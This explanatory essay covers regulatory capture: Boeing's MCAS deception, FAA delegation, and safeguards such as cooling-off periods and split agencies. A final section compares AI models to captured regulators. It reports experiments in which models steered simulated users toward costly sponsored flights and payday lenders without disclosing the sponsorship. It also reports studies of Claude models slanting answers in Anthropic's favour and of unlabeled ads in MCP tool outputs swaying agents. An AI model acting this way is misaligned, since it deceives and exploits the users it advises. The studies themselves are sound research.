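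The MCAS case was mainly one of deception rather than capture, since Boeing would have had less need to hide anything from a captured FAA. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had learned in 2016 that MCAS operated at low speeds and had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

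Delegation made the deception easier, because many of the people best placed to notice it worked for Boeing. In the Laffont–Tirole model, an agency withholds information about a firm from Congress. Here, a Boeing employee representing the FAA could withhold it from the FAA, and Boeing did not need to arrange a reward because it already controlled her salary. In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's two senior MAX managers told the committee's staff that they did not consider the pressure a significant problem. The survey can't show how many findings the pressure changed, and the engineers who questioned MCAS may have kept their concerns inside the company only because no rule required them to raise them elsewhere.

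### The case for keeping delegation

Defenders point to the safety record. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head cited 90 million flights over ten years. This is strong evidence that the whole system of pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and aircraft design worked well, but much weaker evidence for the ODA, since most of the planes on those flights were older designs. The record also leaves out the MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines. The House report examined two Boeing models under the new system, the 787 and the MAX, and the FAA had to ground both. The 787's batteries had caught fire after managers let Boeing's representatives approve them without the steel container that an FAA engineer had proposed.

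A better argument for delegation is that the representatives were good engineers who asked about the single sensor and the repeated activations years before the crashes. An FAA engineer reading Boeing's documents might not have thought to ask, especially since the agency's own guidance contained the four-second assumption. On this view, the representatives found the problem but the reporting lines kept it from reaching the FAA, so the remedy is to protect them and let them report directly to the agency.

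### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress largely took that approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which the House Transportation Committee (2021) soon pressed the FAA to carry out without delay. The law kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve the representatives a company selects.
- Supervisors who interfere with representatives face fines.
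- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA can't delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The disclosure rule would have covered MCAS. The effect of the law's other provisions is less clear. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit to make interference harder but could still retaliate against employees through pay and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The case suggests that the pressure continued, although this time the FAA learned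 of it.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair, kept no record of the removal, and put the panel back without the four bolts that held it in place. The investigators blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and the FAA, which had failed to deal with repeated problems in how Boeing handled such removals.

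The FAA itself had cleared that plane for delivery. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The agency had taken over this job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Its inspectors did not catch the missing bolts, so replacing company inspectors with government ones at the end of production was not enough. Such a check also could not have stopped MCAS, which was part of the approved design. It might have caught the faulty cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors, which the design required but which did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX planes. Boeing knew this by August 2017 and told the FAA only after the first crash.

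Starting in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates. Funk reports that in July 2026 the agency returned the job to Boeing for all MAX and 787 planes, after finding that the two sets of inspectors reached similar results. That finding is only partly reassuring, because Boeing knew it was being evaluated and the FAA's own inspectors had missed the bolts. The agency has also raised the limit it placed on MAX production after the panel failure, from 38 planes a month to 47. It says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, when someone could still have seen that the bolts were missing.

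## Safeguards against capture and how they have worked

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress let the FAA keep delegating plane inspections but tried to protect the engineers who do them. Governments have tried many other defenses against capture, most of which interfere with part of the side deal between an official and a firm. Some make the official harder to reward or leave her with fewer favors to offer. Others force the firm to win over a second agency, or give someone outside the deal a reason to investigate it.

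### Making officials harder to reward

A cooling-off period bars former officials from lobbying their old agency, usually for a year or two. Their contacts lose value in the meantime, so firms have less reason to hire them.

American federal law imposes a one-year lobbying ban, but only on employees whose pay exceeds a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Employees who want to stay free to lobby can keep their pay just below it. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined the records of 22 million federal employees who worked between 2004 and 2021 and found salaries bunched below the threshold in 33 agencies, including the SEC. They estimate that 49 percent of the staff in those agencies responded to the threshold, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay.

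Evidence from the SEC supports this interpretation. Its staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and bunching there began only in 2014. Once the ban applied, SEC lawyers who earned more than the threshold became more active in enforcement, which is good evidence that a ban can change how officials behave while still in office. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with bunching issue fewer rules and impose about 2.1 million fewer hours of compliance work. This is weaker evidence, because the agencies differ in other ways and some of the additional compliance work may not have been worth doing.

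The researchers then built a model to estimate the effects of other policies:

| Policy | Leniency toward firms | People willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| No cooling-off period | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Two-year period | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Lenient officials twice as likely to get caught | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

A longer ban achieves little because officials can still avoid it by keeping their pay down. Better detection drives away more recruits, but it reduces leniency by about 12 percent for each 1 percent of recruits lost, compared with about 4 percent for the longer ban. These results come from a model, and no government has tested them by doubling its rate of detection.

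Bans on lobbying by former officials can also discourage people from running for office. By March 2025, 39 states had such restrictions. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) uses the different dates of these laws to estimate their effect on elections to state legislatures. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, the laws reduced the number of new candidates in each district by 0.12, from an average of 0.91. The chance that a candidate ran unopposed rose by 8.5 percentage points, from 31 percent. Moderates and independents were the most likely to stay away. The study doesn't examine whether the laws led legislators to do fewer favors for future employers, and regulators may respond differently from politicians.

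Rotating officials between posts gives them less time to build trust with a firm, and the practice has some experimental support. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink had people play a bribery game in a laboratory. Bribes were smaller and harmful decisions less common when players got new partners every round than when they kept the same ones. But rotation also moves officials just as they begin to understand an industry, which can leave the agency more dependent on the firms' experts.

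Disclosure makes capture more likely to be exposed. Researchers could count the EPA's private contacts with industry only because the agency kept logs. Publicity can also push legislators to act. Moss and Carpenter cite research on Superfund, the 1980 toxic waste cleanup law, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's objections after national coverage of Love Canal, a neighborhood built on a chemical dump. But disclosure may do little about industry jobs, which in De Chiara and Schwarz's model influence officials because everyone can see them.

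### Leaving officials less to sell

An inspector who can set any fine between zero and $1 million can save a firm up to $1 million. If the law fixes the fine at $200,000, she can still hide a violation, but she can no longer quietly reduce the penalty. Simple rules reduce what a firm can gain from her favor and make departures easier for outsiders to spot.

Japan has such a rule for nuclear plants, which may not place safety-critical equipment on an active fault. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the country's new regulator refused to let the Tsuruga No. 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out that a fault under the building was connected to an active one about 300 meters away. Since doubt counted against the company, it could not get approval by keeping the evidence unclear. A less rigid rule might have let engineers argue, perhaps correctly, that they could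 make the plant safe anyway, but it would also have given the company something to negotiate over.

Bank regulation provides a rough comparison of simple and complicated rules. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators set the capital a bank needed by weighting its assets for risk, and many large banks were moving toward using their own models to do so. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England studied about 100 large banks and found that the simple ratio of capital to total assets in 2006 was a better predictor of which banks would fail than the risk-weighted ratio. But a simple ratio treats safe and dangerous loans alike, which gives banks a reason to choose dangerous ones.

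Governments can also pay officials for finding problems, as the Laffont–Tirole model implies they should. They rarely pay regulators this way, but two field experiments have tested close equivalents.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues, describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random group of plants. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment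 changed several things at once, the results can't be attributed to the accuracy bonus alone. Boeing's representatives worked under something like the old arrangement, since the company chose and paid them.

In the other experiment, described in *Tax Farming Redux* (2016), Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken gave some property tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan, a share of what they collected. After two years, revenue in their areas was about 10 percent higher than elsewhere, but the extra money came from a small number of properties. Most owners paid no more tax and reported paying higher bribes, apparently because a collector who could earn a bonus by taxing them properly now wanted a larger bribe to look away. Laffont and Tirole's premium has to exceed what the firm would pay the official. A smaller premium mainly raises the bribe needed to keep the official silent.

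### Two regulators instead of one

In 1999 Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort proposed splitting a regulator's job between two agencies. Each agency would then know only part of the information about the firm, so it would have less to hide on the firm's behalf. An official who hid evidence would also have to worry that the other agency would expose her. Moss and Carpenter quote Laffont and Martimort's conclusion that separation raises the cost of collusion and "may be an optimal organizational response to the threat of capture".

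Work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty suggests that splitting a regulator's staff into two agencies will fail when even an honest regulator doesn't understand the industry well enough to make good rules, as may happen in a field as complicated as finance. Both agencies would then rely on the firms for expertise.

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the United States tried separating the functions of its offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service. In 2010 the Interior Department moved royalty collection to a new revenue office. In 2011 it divided the remaining functions between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected rigs.

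Five years later, the new safety bureau still had many of the old problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described them in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016). The bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the explosion, and it had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 it had made its environmental staff report to headquarters, so that their concerns would carry weight against oil production, but by 2015 they were again reporting to regional managers. The bureau wrote the missing procedures over the next few years. In 2021 GAO took the restructuring off its list of high-risk programs, according to *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021) by the Energy Workforce & Technology Council, an industry group.

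Enforcement stayed weak in at least one area, the cleanup of old wells and platforms, which companies must plug or remove by a deadline. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* counted more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf that were overdue in June 2023, over three-quarters of those that needed plugging or removal. The safety bureau seldom fined anyone. The leasing bureau held $3.5 billion in bonds against cleanup costs of $40 billion to $70 billion, which taxpayers may have to cover if companies go bankrupt. Making the safety agency separate was evidently not enough to make it tough, although we can't tell from the record how a combined agency would have done.

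On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. In the Interior Department order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that two sets of managers and computer systems were wasteful and that the explosion resulted mainly from companies' mistakes rather than from the old agency's structure. President Obama's commission blamed the companies but also faulted the agency's preoccupation with revenue. The revenue office remains separate, and the safety rules adopted since 2010 are still in force. People who investigated the old agency warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

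In August the merged agency proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The Interior Department's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* presents them as a way to advance "American Energy Dominance". The administration already had that goal before the merger, so the proposal is weak evidence of the new structure's effect. Half of the 2010 reform survives, since leasing and safety are under one director again but that director no longer collects the royalties.

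### Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promotes nuclear power in 2012, when it replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA had to approve each reactor under stricter standards before it could restart. Before 2026, only 14 of the 33 operable reactors had restarted, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The NRA's Tsuruga decision was its first outright rejection, ABC News reported.

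The NRA's strictness looks like independence, but strict regulation can also cause harm. The shutdown of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident made electricity more expensive, and people used less of it in cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that the extra deaths outnumbered those from the accident. The NRA did not order the shutdown, but its slow reviews prolonged it.

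The Hamaoka plant, on a coast at risk of very large earthquakes, shows how much the NRA still depends on the companies for data. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors, and in 2023 the NRA broadly accepted its estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might face. The estimate rested on fraudulent data, which the NRA learned only in February 2025 from an outside tip. According to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026), the company kept falsifying data after hearings began in May 2025. The NRA stopped its review in January 2026, and in July its chairman was considering a formal rejection. As with Boeing and MCAS, this was deception rather than capture, but moving the regulator out of the ministry had not given it a way to check the numbers for itself.

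Some of the NRA's staff are also on loan from the companies it regulates. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, objects in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that some of them work in the licensing department. It concedes that they are a small part of the 1,064 staff, and the rules forbid them to work on matters involving their own employer.

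The NRA still exists, but political support for nuclear power has returned. In January 2026 TEPCO began restarting a reactor for the first time since the accident. Ohno (2026) reports in *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* that in August the government called for the maximum use of nuclear power, with safety as a precondition. The NRA has not yet had to reject a reactor that such a government badly wanted, so the hardest test of its independence may still be to come.

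### Helping consumers check the regulator

Consumers are badly placed to oversee an agency themselves. In a 1989 paper, Laffont and Tirole worked out what would give them a reason to try. They began with a puzzle in American law, which forbids regulators to subsidize electricity and telephone companies, so the companies must recover all their costs from customers. Economists usually object to this because adding the cost of the network to the price of each call discourages calls that would cost almost nothing to carry.

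Laffont and Tirole suggested that the ban on subsidies gives customers a reason to check the agency's cost reports. If taxes cover a company's fixed costs, nobody's bill rises when the agency falsely reports that those costs are high. Without subsidies, a false report raises the price, and customers who can prove it is false can ask a court to overturn the decision.

Suppose that a company's costs are equally likely to be high or low. A false report of high costs takes $10 million from customers, and the company will pay the agency's officials the equivalent of $4 million for one that goes undetected. Customers can find out the truth for $2 million. If the officials never lied, customers would not investigate, so lying would be safe, but if they always lied about low costs, customers would always investigate and catch them. In the model's equilibrium, the officials therefore lie some of the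 time and customers investigate some of the time. Investigating breaks even when one in five reports of high costs is false, which happens when the officials lie about a quarter of the low-cost companies. The officials lose the company's payment if caught, so customers must investigate often enough to make them indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

| Cost of investigating | Officials' pay | Low-cost companies the officials lie about | Reports of high costs that customers investigate |
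|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 million | 25% | 80% |
| $2 million | $4 million | 25% | 50% |
| $1 million | $1 million | 11% | 80% |

In this model, higher pay gives the officials more to lose, so customers can investigate less often and the officials lie at the same rate. Lowering the cost of investigation does reduce lying. Laffont and Tirole concluded that banning subsidies makes the most sense where consumers can investigate at low cost. They counted organizing as part of that cost, and organizing millions of households is usually prohibitively expensive.

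Most American states employ lawyers and accountants as consumer advocates, to represent households when a utility asks for higher prices. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), by Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, found that commissions were less generous to utilities in states with such an advocate. Politics may explain some of the difference, since states where voters were already angry about electricity prices had more reason to create an advocate.

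States can also let voters choose the regulators. When a governor appoints them, voters must weigh electricity prices against schools, taxes and crime, so the governor can favor the utility with less risk of losing votes. A separate election for the commission lets voters judge regulation on its own. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared American states over several decades and found that those with elected regulators had policies more favorable to consumers, including lower household electricity prices.

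Low prices can harm consumers, because a utility that can't recover its costs may postpone repairs. Electing regulators also gives an industry a new way to reward them. In 2014 the parent company of Arizona's largest electric utility secretly gave $10.7 million to political groups, some of which campaigned in the election for the commission that set the utility's prices. The company didn't disclose the payments until 2019.

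The most ambitious proposal is tripartism, from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. They would give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to take the firm to court. A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the agency, and if it won over the group, another could compete for the role. But firms may share less if their opponents are in the room, and a zealous group may block settlements that would have helped the public.

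In insurance, state commissioners fund consumer representatives to take part in the meetings of their national association, and Texas has a public office that argues for policyholders. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarize, found that such programs work best when the representatives share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy. Those conditions are easier to meet in a dispute over one electricity price than in one over the wording of thousands of insurance policies.

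### Courts, auditors and the White House

Courts can strike down a rule after an agency has issued it. The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill, in another chapter from the same book, argues that judges with lifetime tenure are harder to capture than regulators and often notice when the reasoning behind a decision is weak. But judges act only when someone entitled to sue brings a case, and a company facing an expensive rule has a much stronger reason to sue than a member of the public facing a lax one. Judicial review is therefore better at stopping regulation that protects an industry from competitors than at stopping quiet leniency.

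Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from inside, can expose some of that leniency. Interior's inspector general uncovered the gifts in Lake Charles, and the Transportation Department's inspector general documented how little the FAA had understood about MCAS. Both reported after a disaster, although investigators had looked into earlier scandals at the offshore agency. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. Laffont and Tirole noted a related weakness in France, where the national audit office was short of staff and controllers sometimes became advocates for the state companies they oversaw.

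The White House reviews major rules through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which compares their costs and benefits. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that this office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry and depends on none. They want it to review agencies' failures to act as well. Critics doubt that the office is neutral. The Center for Progressive Reform found that about 65 percent of the outsiders who attended its meetings about rules between 2001 and 2011 represented industry, and 12 percent represented public interest groups. Attendance doesn't prove influence, but a review late in the process gives firms that lost at the agency another chance to change the rule.

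Each of these reviewers has to understand the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also writing in the book by Carpenter and Moss, compared three public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of their industries, which he attributed partly to their own scientific expertise. They also had more public support, which may explain some of the difference.

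### Independence from elected officials

Industries often influence a regulator through the politicians above it, as the truckers did when they blocked reform in the early 1970s. To guard against this, Congress gave the members of many American commissions fixed terms and allowed the president to remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935.

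In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without claiming they had done anything wrong. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority held that an agency that writes binding rules and sues companies exercises the president's power, so he must be able to remove its leaders at will. The same day, in a separate case, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of other commissions at will.

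The majority based its opinion on its reading of the Constitution, but it also raised a practical objection to independence, arguing that officials who don't answer to the president often end up with "increased subservience to congressional direction". Research on capture gives this objection some support. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern independent commission, is also the usual example of an agency that relied on the industry it regulated, and in Huntington's account weak support from presidents was one reason. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies where staff held down their pay to protect their job prospects tended to have more autonomy and attract more lobbying. That may be because the most autonomous agencies include financial regulators, whose staff can earn far more in industry.

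Presidential control can expose agencies to capture through the White House. The Minerals Management Service had no protection from the president, and successive administrations pressed it to expand drilling. A firm that wins over the White House can now influence many agencies at once, without waiting for commissioners' terms to expire. Voters can remove a president who favors an industry, but they judge presidents on many other things too.

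Congress could replace some of the lost protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or setting a vote threshold high enough to require support from the minority party. Either rule would give a president a reason not to fire that party's commissioners, since the agency could do little without them. But a commission that can't act can't prosecute anyone, which may suit the firms it regulates.

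## AI models between their users and those who pay for them

Fixed terms gave the members of American commissions some protection from the president. AI models have no comparable protection from the companies that train them, and those companies depend on whoever pays them. More than a billion people use these models, and few of them know what instructions a model is following when it advises them. They are in a similar position to the public dealing with a regulatory agency.

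| In regulation | With an AI model |
|---|---|
| The agency | The model, or the developer that trains it |
| The public | The users |
| The regulated industry | Operators (businesses that build products on the model), advertisers and large customers |
| Lobbying, jobs and information | Training goals, system prompts and revenue |

A developer trains a model by rewarding some answers over others, so a developer that earns money when people buy things could come to reward answers that sell. The people whose ratings guide the training also influence the model. An operator can act more directly by writing instructions into the system prompt, which users usually don't see. Revenue gives customers influence over the developer rather than the model itself, so a customer who supplies a tenth of a company's income can ask for changes to the next version and expect the company to consider them.

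### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the theory of side deals doesn't apply to AI models, because they don't take bribes or look for jobs. A firm has to reward an official, and Congress can offer the official a larger reward. An operator only has to add a sentence to a system prompt. The model needs no reward for following it, and no bonus could make the model more honest. The developer is responsible for how the model treats that sentence, because it depends on training.

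Users who distrust one chatbot can also switch to another in a minute, whereas nobody can choose a different aviation regulator. Competition should therefore protect users well against faults they notice, such as slow answers. It protects them less against a recommendation that costs them $50 more than it should, because they would have to look up the alternatives to notice.

A model can favor a business without being captured. Visitors to an airline's website expect its assistant to recommend only that airline's flights. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. These agents also serve the business openly. The comparison with capture applies when a product is presented as the user's adviser but quietly favors someone else.

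Capture would also be easier to prove in a model than in an agency. Coglianese's difficulty was that nobody can observe what a regulator would have done without the lobbying. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times, change one sentence of its instructions, ask again, and compare the answers.

### How developers rank operators and users

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers (OpenAI's word for operators), then those from users. Below these are defaults that users can change. For example, the model normally avoids abusing people, but will make fun of a user who asks it to.

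A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, bind operators and users alike. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should obey both unless told to do certain things, such as give someone directions for self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the spec clarified how models should relate to teenagers and added a section on being clear about the models' capabilities and limits. The October update covered human intent, oversight, memory and personalization, among other subjects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

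Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, operators second and users third, though it doesn't treat the order as strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, following reasonable instructions without demanding the reasons. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Whatever an operator says, Claude should by default:

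- tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere;
- direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk;
- never deceive people into thinking that they are talking to a human;
- never manipulate users against their own interests, for example by inventing urgency;
- refuse to help with illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data without permission.

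These rules settle the clearest cases. An airline may tell Claude to discuss only its own flights, but it may not have Claude falsely claim that the last seats are about to sell out. A travel site that earns a commission from some airlines is a harder case, because a business may promote the products it prefers, but users may still expect honest advice. Such documents describe how a developer wants its models to behave, and the models may behave differently.

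### A travel assistant with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this harder case on 23 models from seven families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Each model played a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, the researchers told it that the company earned a commission from certain airlines and suggested giving their flights priority. Because this was only a suggestion, a model could recommend another flight without disobeying. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

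Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning level, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the result. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a specific flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The models did not misstate facts such as prices or flight times, but when they mentioned the sponsored flight, on average they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. Some also described the sponsored flight more favorably than the customer's choice. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an impartial assistant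 should do this at most half the time, but Grok 4.1 Fast did it about 95 percent of the time.

The last experiment used payday loans, very expensive short-term loans often made to people with poor credit. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote well-known payday lenders when necessary for the customer's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

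| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight | Recommended payday lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The ranking changes with the test. Claude 4.5 Opus resisted the sponsors most often but was the least likely of these models to disclose them. GPT-5.1 promoted the payday lenders but never advertised a sponsored study service to someone who wanted help with a math problem. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39 percent of its responses. A user therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in one situation will behave well in another.

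#### Richer and poorer customers

The models also treated customers differently according to apparent wealth, which the researchers indicated through details such as occupation. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of well-off customers and 49 percent of disadvantaged ones. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it in 74 percent of trials with well-off customers and far fewer with disadvantaged ones, although Wu and colleagues give the lower rate as 27 percent in one place and 0 in another. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly distinguished between the two groups. The gap widened when models reasoned before answering, mostly because they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers more often.

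To see what drove these choices, Wu and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to the customer and to the company. They assumed that the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight (the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends it divided by the chance that it doesn't) equal

α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The parameter α measures a model's general leaning toward sponsors, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss, and γ its sensitivity to the company's commission.

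Suppose the sponsored flight costs $400, the other costs $220 and the commission is 10 percent. If the customer buys the sponsored flight, the company earns $40 and the customer loses $180. That loss is 0.09 of the wealth of someone with $2,000 and 0.0009 of the wealth of someone with $200,000, so a model with a positive β will protect the poorer customer much more. Most models had a positive β, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. The size of the commission may have mattered little partly because some models already recommended the sponsor so often that they had no room to increase.

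The gap is hard to defend on the grounds that $180 matters less to a rich person, because the rich customer still gets nothing for the money and the models were guessing at wealth from a few details. The models did not reliably protect poorer customers either. When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the sponsored one 21 percent of the time on average.

#### What the experiment says about capture

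Most claims of regulatory capture fail at least one of Carpenter and Moss's three conditions. In the flight experiment, the customer's interest is clear because the sponsored flight costs far more and offers nothing extra. The system prompt records the company's intent in writing. The shift toward the sponsored flight is also large, although the researchers do not report how often each model would have picked it without a sponsorship instruction, which would presumably have been rare.

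But the researchers wrote the instruction themselves, and the customers were simulated. The experiment shows what would happen if a company chose to run its assistant this way. A real travel site might also limit the practice for fear of losing customers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released new ones.

The developers' choices evidently matter, since models given the same instruction behaved so differently. The operator's choices matter too. When the system prompt told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped altogether. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time. So even an operator with good intentions would need to test the model it uses.

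American law already covers part of this conflict of interest. Wu and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. An assistant that hides a sponsorship could break that rule even if every fact it gives is true.

### Advertising inside the tools that models use

An operator who wants a model to promote an airline has to tell it to, but a seller can also influence the model through the information it receives. Models that shop or book for people call outside services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The service replies to the model, and the user sees only what the model passes on. This resembles soft capture, in which a regulator forwards a firm's study instead of doing its own. A shopping assistant that relies on a seller's list may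 repeat the seller's preferences without being told to favor them.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which sponsored labels, list position and promotional wording all changed which products and tools AI agents chose. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, to find out how common such advertising is. Only 579, or 0.57 percent, showed evidence of ads. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads to test queries, the business running the server had inserted the ads itself, without an advertising network.

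The ads were rare but poorly labeled. Of the 6,499 that the researchers collected, 9.3 percent carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42 percent gave no sign of a commercial relationship, an advertiser or a reason for the recommendation. About 65 percent of the links hid the website they led to. Many tools also returned substantially different ads when the researchers asked about the same subject but added that they wanted to buy.

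The true number of ads is probably higher, because the researchers could not test almost 160,000 other servers that required a login. They also couldn't confirm that each ad was paid for. Still, the poor labeling adds a second explanation for undisclosed sponsorship, since a model can't disclose a payment to the user if the tool's output doesn't mention it.

### What models say about their own makers

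A model can also favor a company that has not instructed it to. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user said he was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Only the company's name varied. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities for Google.

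The models might have interpreted the question as being about that company in particular. In a second test, the user asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence with the technology behind today's chatbots, and quoted a skeptical tweet that tagged one company at the end. The choice of company should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

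In a third test, the user had an interesting job at one company and an offer of a better-paid but duller one at another, and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which supports taking the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also summarized the paper in terms more favorable to moving when Anthropic had made the offer. Each answer would look reasonable on its own, so a user could not detect the bias without seeing hundreds of others.

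Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about an offer from Anthropic. The other models mentioned a possible bias less than 1 percent of the time.

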